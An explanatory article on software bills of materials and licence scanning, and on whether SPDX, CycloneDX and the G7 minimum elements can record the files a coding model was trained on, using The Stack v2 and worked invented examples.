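# Can a software bill of materials record what a coding model was trained on?

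## How bills of materials and licence scanning work for ordinary software

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, with their versions, suppliers, hashes and relationships. Companies keep SBOMs to comply with the licences of the open-source code they ship, and to learn quickly whether a newly discovered security flaw affects them. A companion tool, the licence scanner, finds licence texts, notices and copied code in source files and reports which licences apply.

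A coding model (a language model trained to write program code) is also built from other people's files, usually many millions of them, taken from public repositories (the shared folders where projects keep their code and its history). SBOMs and licence scanners document the libraries in a program. Whether they could document a model's training files in the same way depends first on how well they work for ordinary software.

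### From licence lists to security inventories

Software bills of materials began as a way to track licences. A company that sells a router or a television running Linux must comply with the licence of every open-source package on the device, and for years each firm in a supply chain compiled its own list. In 2011 a working group at the Linux Foundation released the first version of SPDX (Software Package Data Exchange, since renamed System Package Data Exchange), a common file format for sharing the names of packages and the licences found in them. SPDX also defines the short licence names that most tools now use, such as `MIT`, `Apache-2.0` and `GPL-2.0-only`. The other main format, CycloneDX, comes from OWASP, a software-security foundation, and was designed more for identifying vulnerable components than for tracking licences.

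Governments took up SBOMs for security reasons. A US executive order of May 2021 mandated them in federal software procurement (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, *Beyond Compliance*, 2026). That December, researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free Java library that programs use to write log messages. An attacker who could get a vulnerable program to log a specially written line of text, for instance by typing it into a search box, could run code on the machine. Updating the library fixed the flaw, but finding the copies took much longer because few organisations had chosen Log4j themselves. It usually arrived as a transitive dependency, a library that another library needs. An organisation with an SBOM for each of its programs could search for `log4j-core` at version 2.14.1 or below and have a list of affected programs the same day. Without SBOMs, its staff had to inspect each program or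 write to each vendor.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which regulates the security of products with digital elements, will make SBOMs mandatory from December 2027, according to *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026). The manufacturer includes the SBOM in the product's technical documentation and must cover at least the top-level dependencies. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the SBOM, but the Act does not require the manufacturer to publish it.

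### What an SBOM contains

The entry for one component is short. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows part of the CycloneDX file for deepface, a Python project for face recognition. One component has the name `facenet-pytorch`, version `2.5.3`, licence `MIT` and identifier `pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3`. The identifier is a package URL, which combines the registry (here PyPI, the Python package index), name and version into one key for looking up the package in other databases.

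The current baseline for SBOM entries is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in July 2026 with agencies from at least a dozen other countries. It replaces a 2021 list of seven fields with a list of 17.

| Field | What it records | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Component Name | The producer's name for the component | Kept |
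| Component Version | The exact release | Kept, revised |
| Component Producer | Who created it (formerly "supplier") | Kept, revised |
| Component Identifiers | Look-up keys such as package URLs | Kept, revised |
| Component Dependency Relationship | Which component needs which | Kept |
| Component License | The licences on which it is available | New |
| Component Hash Value | A fingerprint of the executable file | New |
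| Component Hash Algorithm | The method behind the fingerprint | New |
| SBOM Author | Who made the list | Kept, revised |
| SBOM Author Signature | The author's digital signature | New |
| SBOM Data Format Name | SPDX, CycloneDX or another format | New |
| SBOM Data Format Version | The version of that format | New |
| SBOM Generation Context | Whether the author made the list before, during or after the build | New |
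| SBOM Timestamp | The time of the last change | Kept |
| SBOM Tool Name | The program that generated the list | New |
| SBOM Tool Version | The version of that program | New |
| SBOM Version | Which edition of the list this is | New |

Licences were the original reason for SPDX, but the American baseline did not include them until 2026. CISA says they were added because of the risk of copyright infringement claims, and warns that licence information can be incorrect or fraudulent.

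The baseline also now includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's content. The SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives an unrelated one. Anyone who has the file can recompute the hash and compare, but nobody can recover the content from the hash. CISA's hash field covers the executable artefact, which is the built file that ships. An SBOM author without access to that file should mark the value as unknown. For source code, the identifiers field can hold a hash-based name such as the SWHID.

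The list as a whole should cover all components, including transitive dependencies, so that a recipient who does not find a vulnerable library on it can conclude that the flaw does not affect the program. It may leave out files that are not code. Where a value is missing, the author should state whether it is unknown or deliberately withheld. The signature shows that nobody has altered the list since the author signed it, but not that the list is accurate or complete. CISA places accuracy and completeness outside the scope of the minimum elements and suggests that recipients use binary analysis tools to look for components the author left out.

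### Permissive and copyleft duties

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 allow nearly any reuse, including in closed commercial products, if the distributor keeps the copyright notices and the licence text. Apache-2.0 also requires distributors to mark the files they modified and to include any NOTICE file with the code. A user who sues, claiming that the software infringes a patent, loses the patent permission that Apache-2.0 grants.

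Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), impose more conditions. Anyone who distributes a work derived from GPL code must license the whole work under the same terms and make the source code available. Version 2 also forbids distributors from placing further restrictions on recipients.

Most of these duties apply only when a company distributes the software. Philippe Ombredanne, who maintains the licence scanner ScanCode, writes in *Free and Open Source Software License Compliance* (2020) that few conditions apply to software a company only runs internally, but giving it to a third party triggers the duties of attribution and redistribution. Distribution includes offering a download or supplying a device with the software on it, and may include running a website that sends JavaScript to run in the visitor's browser.

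SPDX records a component's licence terms as an expression. `MIT AND Apache-2.0` means both sets of terms apply, `MIT OR GPL-2.0-only` lets the recipient choose, and `WITH` attaches a named exception to a licence. `GPL-2.0-only` covers version 2 alone, while `GPL-2.0-or-later` lets the recipient use version 3 instead.

### The steps of a licence scan

According to ScanCode Toolkit's *How does ScanCode detect licenses?*, the program lists the files, classifies them by type, unpacks any archives, extracts the text, and then searches it for licences and copyright statements.

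The easiest place to look for a licence is the package manifest, a small file that gives the package's name, version and often its licence. Manifests in some ecosystems contain no licence information, as Ombredanne notes of Go.

The scanner then reads the files themselves. An SPDX tag, a comment line such as `SPDX-License-Identifier: MIT` at the top of a file, needs no interpretation. Older files have free-text headers with no standard wording. Ombredanne reports that the Linux kernel source code, before a clean-up, had about 800 different ways of placing a file under the GPL.

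Scanners handle that variety by combining several kinds of text matching. Some methods search for handwritten patterns, which are short phrases typical of one licence. Nomos, one of the scanners in the Linux Foundation's FOSSology project, works down a hierarchy of such phrases and returns only `GPL` or `BSD` when the phrases do not identify the version. Other methods compute how similar a passage is to each known licence. FOSSology's Monk scanner does this with the Jaccard index, the number of elements that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. The most exact method, which also takes the most computation, aligns the two texts word by word. ScanCode uses all of these methods, with an index of over 32,000 licence texts and variants, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). GitHub's built-in detector recognises 49 licences.

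A scanner can match a licence notice well even when the notice doesn't make clear which version applies. In an example from the ScanCode Toolkit documentation, a file contains the words "Licensed under the GPL", and the scanner returns `GPL-1.0-or-later` with a score of 100. The score measures only how closely the words fit a detection rule. Because the notice names no version, the scanner uses the broadest reading, since the GPL lets the recipient choose any version in that case.

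Some files have no licence text, so the scanner needs an index of known open-source code to check them against. It looks up a hash of each whole file, which finds only exact copies, and looser fingerprints of snippets, which can find near-duplicates. The index has to be very large. Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, already held more than 8 billion unique files when Ombredanne wrote in 2020. The method also produces many false positives because open-source projects often copy from one another. One snippet may turn up in many places, and a person then has to decide which was the source.

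In the last step, a reviewer examines the files and decides which licence applies. SPDX records this conclusion in `licenseConcluded`, and the licence that the project states for itself in `licenseDeclared`. A reviewer who takes no position writes `NOASSERTION`. The distinction matters because declarations are often incomplete. Of 4,892 popular packages in a survey that Ombredanne describes, roughly 75% declared a top-level licence, but that licence agreed with the notices in the individual files in fewer than 15%. *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar result, in which the top-level licence did not reflect every licence inside about half of the projects.

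### A small program with three sources

Take an invented Python program, `tally`, whose author has declared it to be under the MIT licence. It uses an MIT library for reading tables and an Apache-2.0 library for fetching web pages. The author has also pasted in one file, `fastsort.py`, from a project under GPL-2.0-only, and deleted the header. A full scan, followed by a review, would give entries like these (the hashes are made up and cut short):

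| Component | Identifier | SHA-256 | Declared | Concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tally` 1.0.0 | `pkg:pypi/tally@1.0.0` | `51d0…` | `MIT` | `MIT AND Apache-2.0 AND GPL-2.0-only` |
| `tablereader` 2.1.0 | `pkg:pypi/tablereader@2.1.0` | `a93e…` | `MIT` | `MIT` |
| `netfetch` 4.0.3 | `pkg:pypi/netfetch@4.0.3` | `07bc…` | `Apache-2.0` | `Apache-2.0` |
| `fastsort.py` | none | `e41f…` | `NOASSERTION` | `GPL-2.0-only` |

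The combined expression in the first row is valid SPDX, but nobody can lawfully distribute `tally` on those terms. Because of the copied file, the whole program must be distributed under version 2 of the GPL. Such a program can include MIT code but not Apache-2.0 code, because the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, considers the patent clause in Apache-2.0 a further restriction of the kind that version 2 forbids. Version 3 allows Apache-2.0 code, so there would be no conflict if the file's licence were `GPL-2.0-or-later`. The author can rewrite the file, replace the web library or ask the file's owner for other terms. The conflict hardly matters if the program never leaves the author's own company.

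An SPDX expression only records licence terms, so another tool has to find conflicts between them. *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (2025) reports that commercial products tend to check for basic conflicts using prepared compatibility tables. It also describes a research tool that extends the check to 3,256 licences.

A tool that reads only manifests would miss the fourth row, `fastsort.py`. It would list the two libraries, combine their licences as `MIT AND Apache-2.0` and find nothing wrong. Text matching would also fail because the file's header is gone, so only a look-up in an index of known code would reveal where the file came from. CISA treats copied code as effectively a dependency and lets the SBOM author list it as if it were a local fork of the original project, but the author can do this only if they know the code was copied.

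Copying of this kind is common, and developers rarely document it. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) examined a 0.1% sample of the commits (saved changes) in World of Code, a large collection of public project histories, and found 690,500 instances of files being copied between projects. Developers recorded a traceable origin for only 4.3% of the copies and a version for 2.0%. PointCloudLibrary contained code cloned from the compression library zlib, and a known security flaw in that code went unrepaired for nearly nine years because no dependency scanner could connect the copy to the warning about the original.

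He and colleagues also describe a real case like `tally`. The forum software Discourse includes an Apache-2.0 file in its GPLv2 repository without recording where the file came from, and they call this a licence conflict that downstream packagers inherit. It may not be a conflict if the GPLv2 grant says "or later", because a packager could then move to version 3, which is compatible with Apache-2.0.

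### How often the tools disagree

Wang and colleagues ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 GitHub repositories and compared the results in pairs. On average, two tools agreed on 7.84% of the packages in C and C++ projects, 12.77% in Java and 10.09% in Python. A year later, with newer versions of the same tools, the figures fell to 6.77%, 8.70% and 8.42%. To measure accuracy, the researchers identified by hand the 660 packages that 100 Python repositories depended on. GitHub's command-line tool found the largest share, 58.50%, though it produced a usable file for only 36 of the repositories. The tools were less accurate on licences. The best, from Microsoft, gave the right licence for 18.49% of the packages it had correctly identified.

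Much of the disagreement between tools over packages arises because they count different things. Prado and colleagues tested three generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects, each with a fresh lockfile, a file that pins every dependency to an exact version. On JavaScript, cdxgen reported 98.72% of the packages in the lockfiles, Syft 43.78% and Trivy 32.71%. Syft and Trivy scored low mostly because they leave out libraries used only for development and testing. On Rust, Syft reported 100%. When the researchers removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs. Identification can therefore be close to perfect, but it depends on an earlier process having recorded exactly what went in.

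Even with a lockfile, the tools often leave the licence field empty. In the same tests, cdxgen filled it for 75.8% of JavaScript components, Syft for 60.2% and Trivy for none, and all three left it empty for every Rust component. Only cdxgen supplied hashes. Bhuiyan and colleagues collected the SBOMs that GitHub generates for 10,000 popular repositories and found that more than half of the projects in C, C++, Go, PHP and Swift had no licence information for any dependency.

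Dedicated licence scanners do much better, on a narrower task. *From One to Hundreds* (2020) reports that 95% of 776 manually checked ScanCode results from JavaScript projects were correct. Most of the errors involved brief mentions of a licence. In one project's README, the scanner reported GPL-2.0 where the researchers found MIT. Such a check can show that the scanner read the text in a file correctly, but not that whoever put the text there had the right to license the code.

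### How a coding model is made, and four questions

The makers of a coding model collect source files, mostly from public repositories. They filter out binaries, machine-generated files and sometimes files under licences they do not want. They then use hashes to find exact copies and looser fingerprints to find near copies, and remove the duplicates so that a library pasted into thousands of repositories does not appear thousands of times in the training data. Software splits the remaining text into short runs of characters, called tokens, and gives each distinct token a number. During training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, which are often billions of numbers, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The maker then ships the weights. An SBOM for the finished product can list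 them as one component with one hash, next to the libraries that run them, but the weights contain no manifest or file headers for a scanner to read.

CISA applies its 17 fields to AI software like any other and leaves the extra fields that a model may need to separate guidance. A list of training data could take many forms, from a line on a web page to a full training manifest that identifies every file. Four questions apply to any of them:

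1. Are the items identified? A package URL or a hash points to one exact release or file. The name of a website, or a phrase such as "public code", does not.
2. Are the licences right? A declared licence can be incomplete, and a copied file may have lost its terms on the way.
3. Can an outsider check the list against the product? The buyer of an ordinary program can unpack it, compute hashes and look for components that the list leaves out. The buyer of a model holds only the weights.
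4. Who may see it? A list can be public, or open only to customers under contract or to a regulator on request, and only those who can see it can find its errors.

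## The G7 and SPDX formats for listing training data

SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main SBOM formats, now have entries for models and datasets. An SBOM that uses them is called an AI bill of materials (AI BOM), or in official documents an "SBOM for AI". In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a list of the minimum it should contain. A company could use SPDX to list every file in a coding model's training set with its hash and licence, but neither SPDX nor the G7 list requires this. An entry can meet the G7 minimum without naming any repositories.

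### How SPDX came to cover AI

The SPDX community formed an AI working group in 2021. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's work from the inside. By May 2024, 92 people had taken part in its 82 meetings, but only 20 had come to more than six. The members first collected every field that might be useful, then compared their list with existing documentation, such as model cards (short descriptions of a model's purpose, training and limits) and datasheets (the equivalent for datasets). They considered 103 fields in all and accepted a field only if it was relevant, it could be represented, and the group agreed that it was necessary.

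SPDX 3.0, released on 16 April 2024, added the new fields in two profiles, each an optional group of fields on one subject. The AI profile describes a model's type, settings, training, test results, energy use and known limitations. The Dataset profile covers where the data came from, how its makers collected and processed it, how large it is, and whether it has known biases or sensitive personal information. Rajbahadur and colleagues count 36 new fields in total, although their counts for the two profiles, 20 for AI and 18 for Dataset, add up to 38.

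The Dataset profile in SPDX's version 3.0.1 specification (2024) requires only six of its fields: the type of data, the originator, the download location, the build time, the release time and the primary purpose. The working group deliberately kept the number low. Practitioners had objected to early drafts meant to capture everything, because most organisations do not keep such detailed records. A full AI BOM for a self-driving car could take up several gigabytes. Even the makers of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard image collections, do not fully disclose their sources.

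To keep SPDX simple, the group also merged several kinds of information about the origin of data into one free-text field, `dataCollectionProcess`, after a discussion at a conference in Japan in 2022. For energy use and test results, the members replaced free text with structured values so that software could query them. A program can therefore sort models by energy use, but it cannot reliably extract a list of repositories from `dataCollectionProcess`. The SPDX AI Working Group's website gives a minimal record for an invented text classifier, which includes the model's energy use per prediction and a test score but no training data.

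Rajbahadur and colleagues tested the new fields against 46 requirements drawn from eight earlier studies, including one to record each dataset's original sources and licence restrictions. They found a place in SPDX for all 46. This shows that SPDX can hold the information, but not that software can retrieve it, and the researchers warn that free-text fields may limit automation. When a multinational software company tried out the format, web scraping and outside databases filled 40% of the fields for third-party models. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) reports that tools remain scarce and presents a generator its authors built.

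### How SPDX can list the files in a dataset

An SPDX 3.0 document consists of elements, such as packages and files, and relationships between them. A dataset is a kind of package, so an author can describe its contents in the same way as a program's. A `trainedOn` relationship links a model to a dataset, and a `contains` relationship links the dataset to the files or packages inside it. SPDX explicitly allows a package to be a snapshot of a Git repository. A `Snippet` element can describe part of a file that came from somewhere else.

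Each file can have its own licences and a hash-based identifier. SPDX's *ContentIdentifierType* allows two kinds of identifier, the SWHID and the gitoid, which uses the hashing method of the version-control program Git. File-level records are older than the AI profiles. *sbom-unifier* (2026) lists a checksum and a concluded licence among the file fields of SPDX 2.3, an earlier version. The AI extension added the dataset package and the `trainedOn` link.

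All of this detail is optional. The conformance rule in SPDX's *Dataset* requires every dataset package to have exactly one declared-licence relationship and exactly one concluded-licence relationship, but it does not mention the files inside. Either licence can be a combined expression such as `MIT AND GPL-3.0-only`, but the expression does not show which files are under which licence.

SPDX also lets the author mark a relationship as complete, incomplete or `noAssertion`. This matters because a repository owner who does not find their project on a training list needs to know whether the list is exhaustive. However, the mark is only the author's statement, and the format cannot verify it.

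The SPDX project is preparing version 3.0 as an update to the international standard ISO/IEC 5962, and the ISO/IEC draft includes both profiles. For version 3.1, the working group plans to add fields for a model's history of fine-tuning (further training on new data).

### The CycloneDX counterpart

CycloneDX 1.5 added a component type for models, `machine-learning-model`, according to the trade publication Cloud Wars. The component can include a model card. In an example from CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards*, the model card refers to a dataset named "Speech Training Data", which is listed as a separate component. This reference serves the same purpose as `trainedOn` in SPDX. According to the schema text in mix_sbom's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.ModelCard*, every model component should have a model card, which typically, but not necessarily, names the training datasets.

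Rajbahadur and colleagues, who helped write the competing SPDX format, argue that CycloneDX does not capture a model's full life cycle, but they call it a credible alternative. The two formats differ little for listing training files, because a CycloneDX component can contain other components with their own hashes and licences.

### The G7 minimum elements

*SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements*, by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, sets out the fields for AI that CISA left out of its general baseline. Italy and Germany led the work, and CISA published it jointly with the cybersecurity agencies of Germany, Italy, France, Canada, the United Kingdom and Japan, in collaboration with the European Commission. The announcement from the French agency, ANSSI, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), is dated 13 May and presents the elements as guidelines on what people can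 reasonably expect.

The elements are voluntary. The working group states that they create no requirements, standards or legislation, although some jurisdictions may require similar information under their own laws. The elements add to the ordinary SBOM fields and do not replace them.

There are 50 elements in seven clusters. Metadata (10 elements) describes the SBOM itself, including its author and the tool that generated it. System Level Properties (9) covers the AI system as a whole, and Models (13) covers each model in it. Infrastructure (2) lists supporting software and hardware, Security Properties (4) lists protective measures and known vulnerabilities, and Key Performance Indicators (2) gives security test results and figures such as uptime. The remaining cluster, Datasets Properties, has ten elements:

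| Element | What it records | Examples from the working group |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset name | The creator's name for the dataset | A public name |
| Dataset description | What the dataset is for | Pre-training, fine-tuning or evaluation; private or public |
| Dataset content | Subject matter and format | Medical records; JSON; video |
| Dataset identifier | Information that singles out the dataset | A URL or URI |
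| Dataset hash | A fingerprint of the dataset | The hash over the dataset file |
| Dataset provenance | Origin, collection and processing | Contributing organisations; web crawling; labelling steps |
| Dataset statistical properties | Statistics, where relevant | Mean, median, range |
| Dataset sensitivity | The type of data, by sensitivity | Personal, freely accessible or copyright-protected data |
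| Dataset dependency relationship | Software used on the dataset, and any dataset it derives from | Labelling and filtering tools |
| Dataset license | The type of licence | A link to the dataset's licensing document |

The examples are illustrations, so an author is free to give more detail than they suggest.

### The elements that matter for code

The working group's examples of dataset identifiers are web addresses, and whoever controls an address can change what is there. For models, the group recommends established software identifiers and also allows the SWHID, which it does not mention for datasets. The Models cluster also has a version and a timestamp, which the dataset cluster lacks. If a company replaces a dataset with a new edition at the same address, the hash may be the only element that changes.

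That hash covers the dataset as a whole, so nobody can use it to tell whether the dataset contains a particular file. It also changes completely if the maker removes one file at its owner's request or packs the same files in a different order.

Provenance could be the most informative element, since it can record sources, contributing organisations and every processing step. But it can also be filled in with very little detail. The group gives "web crawling" as an example of a collection method, and an entry such as "web crawling of public repositories" would be true of many different selections of code.

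The sensitivity element includes whether the dataset contains copyright-protected data. Code datasets nearly always do, because MIT-licensed code is under copyright just as GPL code is, and the licence is the owner's permission to use it. Code from public repositories is usually "freely accessible" as well. Both labels would be correct for a dataset of only permissively licensed code and for one full of copyleft code.

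The dependency relationship is more useful when a company builds its dataset from an existing one. The company should then name the parent dataset, so that readers can consult any records the parent has. But the examples for this element are names of tools, and readers cannot tell from a filtering tool's name which files it removed.

The licence element causes the most trouble, because several licences can be involved. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* notes that a bill of materials can have a different licence from the components it describes. The publisher of a dataset may also license their own work in selecting and arranging the files. That licence does not change the terms on files that other people wrote, which are the terms that matter to the owners of the code.

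The only example for this element is a link to one licensing document. That is enough for a set of photographs that a company commissioned itself, but a code dataset can hold files under hundreds of licences. Its maker could satisfy the element by linking to a notice that says each file keeps its original licence. The notice would be accurate, but the reader would still have to find out what those licences are.

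### Three repositories, recorded twice

Take an invented dataset, `trio`, with four files from three public repositories. `gridmath` is under the MIT licence, `parsetree` is under GPL-3.0-only, and `pocketlog` has no licence. The developers of `gridmath` have copied `lexer.py` from `parsetree` without changing it, so the GPL header is still at the top. The maker of the dataset packs the four files into an archive, keeps it private and trains a model, `trio-coder`, on it. The following entry would meet the G7 minimum (the hashes and addresses in this example are made up):

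| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | `trio` |
| Description | Private dataset for pre-training |
| Content | Source code in plain text |
| Identifier | `https://data.example.org/trio` |
| Hash | `9b3e…` |
| Provenance | Web crawling of public repositories by Example Lab |
| Statistical properties | 4 files, mean length 120 lines |
| Sensitivity | Freely accessible; copyright-protected |
| Dependency relationship | In-house crawler, version 2 |
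| License | `https://data.example.org/trio/licence` |

In SPDX, the author could create a dataset package for `trio`, a package for each repository snapshot and an element for each file. `contains` relationships would connect them, and a `trainedOn` relationship would link `trio-coder` to `trio`. The entries for the files would hold this information:

| File | Content identifier | Declared | Concluded |
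|---|---|---|---|
| `gridmath/solve.py` | `swh:1:cnt:18be…` | `MIT` | `MIT` |
| `gridmath/lexer.py` | `swh:1:cnt:c07d…` | `GPL-3.0-only` | `GPL-3.0-only` |
| `parsetree/lexer.py` | `swh:1:cnt:c07d…` | `GPL-3.0-only` | `GPL-3.0-only` |
| `pocketlog/log.js` | `swh:1:cnt:5f93…` | `NONE` | `NONE` |

In SPDX's own JSON notation, the second row begins with a file element, followed by a relationship for its concluded licence:

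```json
{
  "type": "software_File",
  "spdxId": "https://data.example.org/trio/file-2",
  "creationInfo": "_:info",
  "name": "gridmath/lexer.py",
  "software_contentIdentifier": [{
    "type": "software_ContentIdentifier",
    "software_contentIdentifierType": "swhid",
    "software_contentIdentifierValue": "swh:1:cnt:c07d…"
  }]
},
{
  "type": "Relationship",
  "spdxId": "https://data.example.org/trio/rel-7",
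  "creationInfo": "_:info",
  "from": "https://data.example.org/trio/file-2",
  "relationshipType": "hasConcludedLicense",
  "to": ["https://data.example.org/trio/gpl-3.0-only"]
}
```

The two copies of `lexer.py` have the same identifier because, according to SWHID's *Core identifiers*, a file's SWHID depends only on its content, not its name. The identifier specifies the exact text but not which repository the maker took it from, so the record also needs the repository packages. If the maker removed duplicates and kept only the copy in `gridmath`, a record that took each file's licence from its repository would list GPL code as MIT.

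`NONE` in the last row means that the author looked for a licence and found none. `NOASSERTION` would leave open whether there is one. The difference matters because nobody has general permission to copy code published without a licence, whereas an unchecked file may turn out to be under the MIT licence.

Suppose the owner of `parsetree` wants to know whether `trio-coder` was trained on their code. They can compute the SWHID of `lexer.py` and search the SPDX list for it. They can't check with the G7 entry, because it gives the address of a private dataset and the hash of an archive they can't download. A customer who wants to avoid models trained on copyleft code can't rely on the G7 entry either, because it doesn't show that `trio` includes copyleft code or that one file has no licence.

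Other people can also correct the SPDX list by fetching the public repositories, recomputing the hashes, reading the headers and challenging a concluded licence. If `trio` were public, a recipient of the G7 entry could download the archive, scan it and rebuild much of the second table. The G7 entry is therefore least useful when the dataset is private. Neither version proves that the maker trained the model on these four files and no others.

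### How much detail to ask for

The size of the record is one reason to prefer short entries. The SPDX text for one file in the example, with both its licence relationships, is about 900 bytes. For 100 million files that would be 90 gigabytes before compression, far more than the self-driving car record that the SPDX working group considered impractical. The SWHIDs alone, at 50 characters each, would be 5 gigabytes.

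A company can avoid most of this by keeping the list in a separate file and recording only its hash. SPDX already accepts this kind of identifier for an input manifest, which is a list of the items that went into an artefact. The AI BOM then stays short, and the company cannot alter the list later without changing the hash. However, a reader without the list cannot learn its contents from the hash.

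Listing whole repositories is another way to save space, since one revision identifier covers every file in a snapshot. But the makers of coding models filter out many files before training, so a revision would include code that the model was not trained on. A repository-level record of `trio` would also list `gridmath` as MIT and miss the copied GPL file.

A company may also regard its selection of files as a trade secret, because choosing and filtering good training data takes effort and a competitor with the full list could copy the result. The G7 working group does not make this argument. Publishing only hashes would give little protection, because the files are public and anyone with a large archive of code could look the hashes up. The company could instead publish a short entry and show the full list to customers under contract or to a regulator, but then most owners of the code could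 not check the list.

The G7 working group wrote its elements for security rather than licence compliance, which partly explains why they are brief. An organisation that runs an AI system needs to know which models and libraries the system depends on, and a hash of the whole dataset is enough to detect tampering with the archive. Yet security is also a reason to list individual files. If researchers discover that someone planted malicious code in a public repository, a company will want to know whether its model was trained on that code. SBOMs made this kind of search possible for Log4j, but a company cannot do it if its only record of the training data is "web crawling".

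The SPDX working group's main objection was that organisations often do not have detailed records. This is less convincing for coding models, because their makers already compute file hashes to remove duplicates and would only need to keep them. Licences take more work, since someone has to scan millions of files and settle the doubtful cases, but the maker can list the files first. A list with a hash for every file and `NOASSERTION` in every licence field would let other people look up the public files and scan them.

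## The Stack v2: a training set published as a list of file hashes

In February 2024 the BigCode project published a similar list, The Stack v2. BigCode is an open research collaboration on coding models, led since September 2022 by ServiceNow, a business-software company, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The dataset identifies source files from public GitHub repositories by hash and gives each file's repository, path and detected licences. The files stay in the Software Heritage archive. BigCode used a filtered part of the dataset to train StarCoder2, three coding models with 3, 7 and 15 billion weights. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the filtering and training.

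The Stack v1, the first version of the dataset, contained the files themselves, which totalled 6.4 terabytes. BigCode's *The Stack* reports that version 1.0 accepted 18 licences, including three weak copyleft ones (MPL, EPL and LGPL), and that version 1.1 dropped those three and extended the list to 193. Weak copyleft licences require changes to the licensed code to stay under the same terms but allow closed code around it. BigCode trained its first StarCoder model on version 1.2. For version 2, it turned to Software Heritage, which had just set conditions for training models on its archive.

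### Software Heritage's three principles

Software Heritage (2023) published its conditions on 19 October 2023:

1. Anyone who trains a model on the archive must release the model under a suitable open licence, with the documentation and tools needed to use it.
2. They must identify the training data they took from the archive "fully and precisely", for example by publishing its SWHIDs.
3. Where possible, authors should have a way to exclude their archived code before training begins.

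The second principle goes well beyond the G7 minimum. Software Heritage wanted outsiders to be able to check whether a model's makers had used a particular piece of code, and to credit its author when generated code resembles it. Anyone can already get the files from the archive, so a model's makers only need to publish the identifiers. The principle does not cover data from other sources.

The principles began as a statement of whom Software Heritage would consider working with. Hugging Face's *Terms of Use for The Stack v2* makes following them a condition for anyone who trains a model on the dataset.

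Software Heritage's *Pioneering the Future of Code Preservation and AI with StarCoder2* (2024) calls StarCoder2 the first coding model built on the archive and "fully aligned" with the principles. StarCoder2 is fully aligned only if "open licence" is read generously, because its licence, OpenRAIL-M, restricts what people may use the model for. Some developers objected to the principles themselves. One, posting as see shy jo, wrote that the principles were not enough to respect developers' work and that the third was too weak.

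### How BigCode selected the files

Software Heritage regularly copies public repositories and stores them as one graph, which links each file to the folders, revisions and repositories that contain it. BigCode started from the 6 September 2023 edition of the graph. It took the latest archived copy of every GitHub repository, kept only the newest revision of the main branch, and dropped repositories whose entire contents matched another's. It also skipped files of 10 megabytes or more after compression. This left 67.5 terabytes of code.

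BigCode next looked for the repositories' licences. GH Archive, a record of public activity on GitHub, had none for 96.93% of them. For these, BigCode ran ScanCode on files whose names suggest licence information, such as `LICENSE`, `MIT.txt` or `README.md`, and applied any licence it found to all files in the same folder and the folders below. It did not scan the headers of ordinary source files, which is one reason many of the labels are wrong, as the next section explains.

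BigCode then sorted the files into three groups:

| Group | Decision | Change from The Stack v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence | Kept | None |
| No licence found | Kept | Newly included |
| Copyleft, commercial or other non-permissive licence | Removed | None since version 1.1 |

Lozhkov and colleagues left out copyleft code because they were unsure how its community felt about training, and because there was relatively little of it. This is odd in copyright terms, because they removed code whose owners permit copying on certain conditions but kept code that nobody has general permission to copy. The choice makes more sense as a guess about which developers would object than as an application of their licences.

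BigCode also removed near-duplicates. It broke each file into overlapping runs of five tokens and compared files by the Jaccard index, the measure that FOSSology's Monk scanner uses for licence texts. Comparing every pair among hundreds of millions of files would take far too long, so the software first reduced each file to a short signature called a MinHash and compared only files with similar signatures. It treated files as duplicates if their index was 0.7 or higher. Two files with 100 distinct runs each reach 0.7 if they share 83. From each group of duplicates, BigCode kept the file whose repository had the most stars and forks (GitHub's counts of users who bookmarked or copied a project) and broke ties by the date of the latest commit.

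Other filters removed machine-generated files, files with extremely long lines and files made up mostly of encoded data. A malware scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files. BigCode also cut back some languages so they would not dominate the training, and reduced Java and JavaScript to about 200 gigabytes each. In 32 popular languages, 784 million files remained after BigCode removed near-duplicates, and 528 million remained after all the other steps.

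Readers need the list itself because they couldn't work out which files remained from a description of these rules alone. BigCode could still drop a Java file that passed every filter when it reduced the language to its quota.

### How a file gets its SWHID

The identifier of a file begins with `swh:1:cnt:`, which gives the name of the scheme, its version and the type of object (`cnt` for contents). The remaining 40 characters are a hash. To compute it, a program joins together:

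- the word `blob` and a space,
- the length of the file in bytes,
- a zero byte,
- the content of the file.

It then applies the hash function SHA-1 to the whole string. For a file that contains only the word `hello` and a line break (six bytes), the program hashes `blob 6`, a zero byte and those six bytes, and the file's SWHID is `swh:1:cnt:ce013625030ba8dba906f756967f9e9ca394464a`.

A file's SWHID depends only on the file's content and length, so the two copies of `lexer.py` in the previous section have the same identifier. If a text editor replaces Unix line breaks with Windows ones, the file looks the same on screen but gets a different SWHID.

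SWHID also defines an identifier for each folder, which is a hash of the names, access rights and identifiers of the items inside it. Renaming `lexer.py` changes the folder's identifier but not the file's. Because a folder's hash depends on everything below it, BigCode could find identical repositories by comparing one hash per repository.

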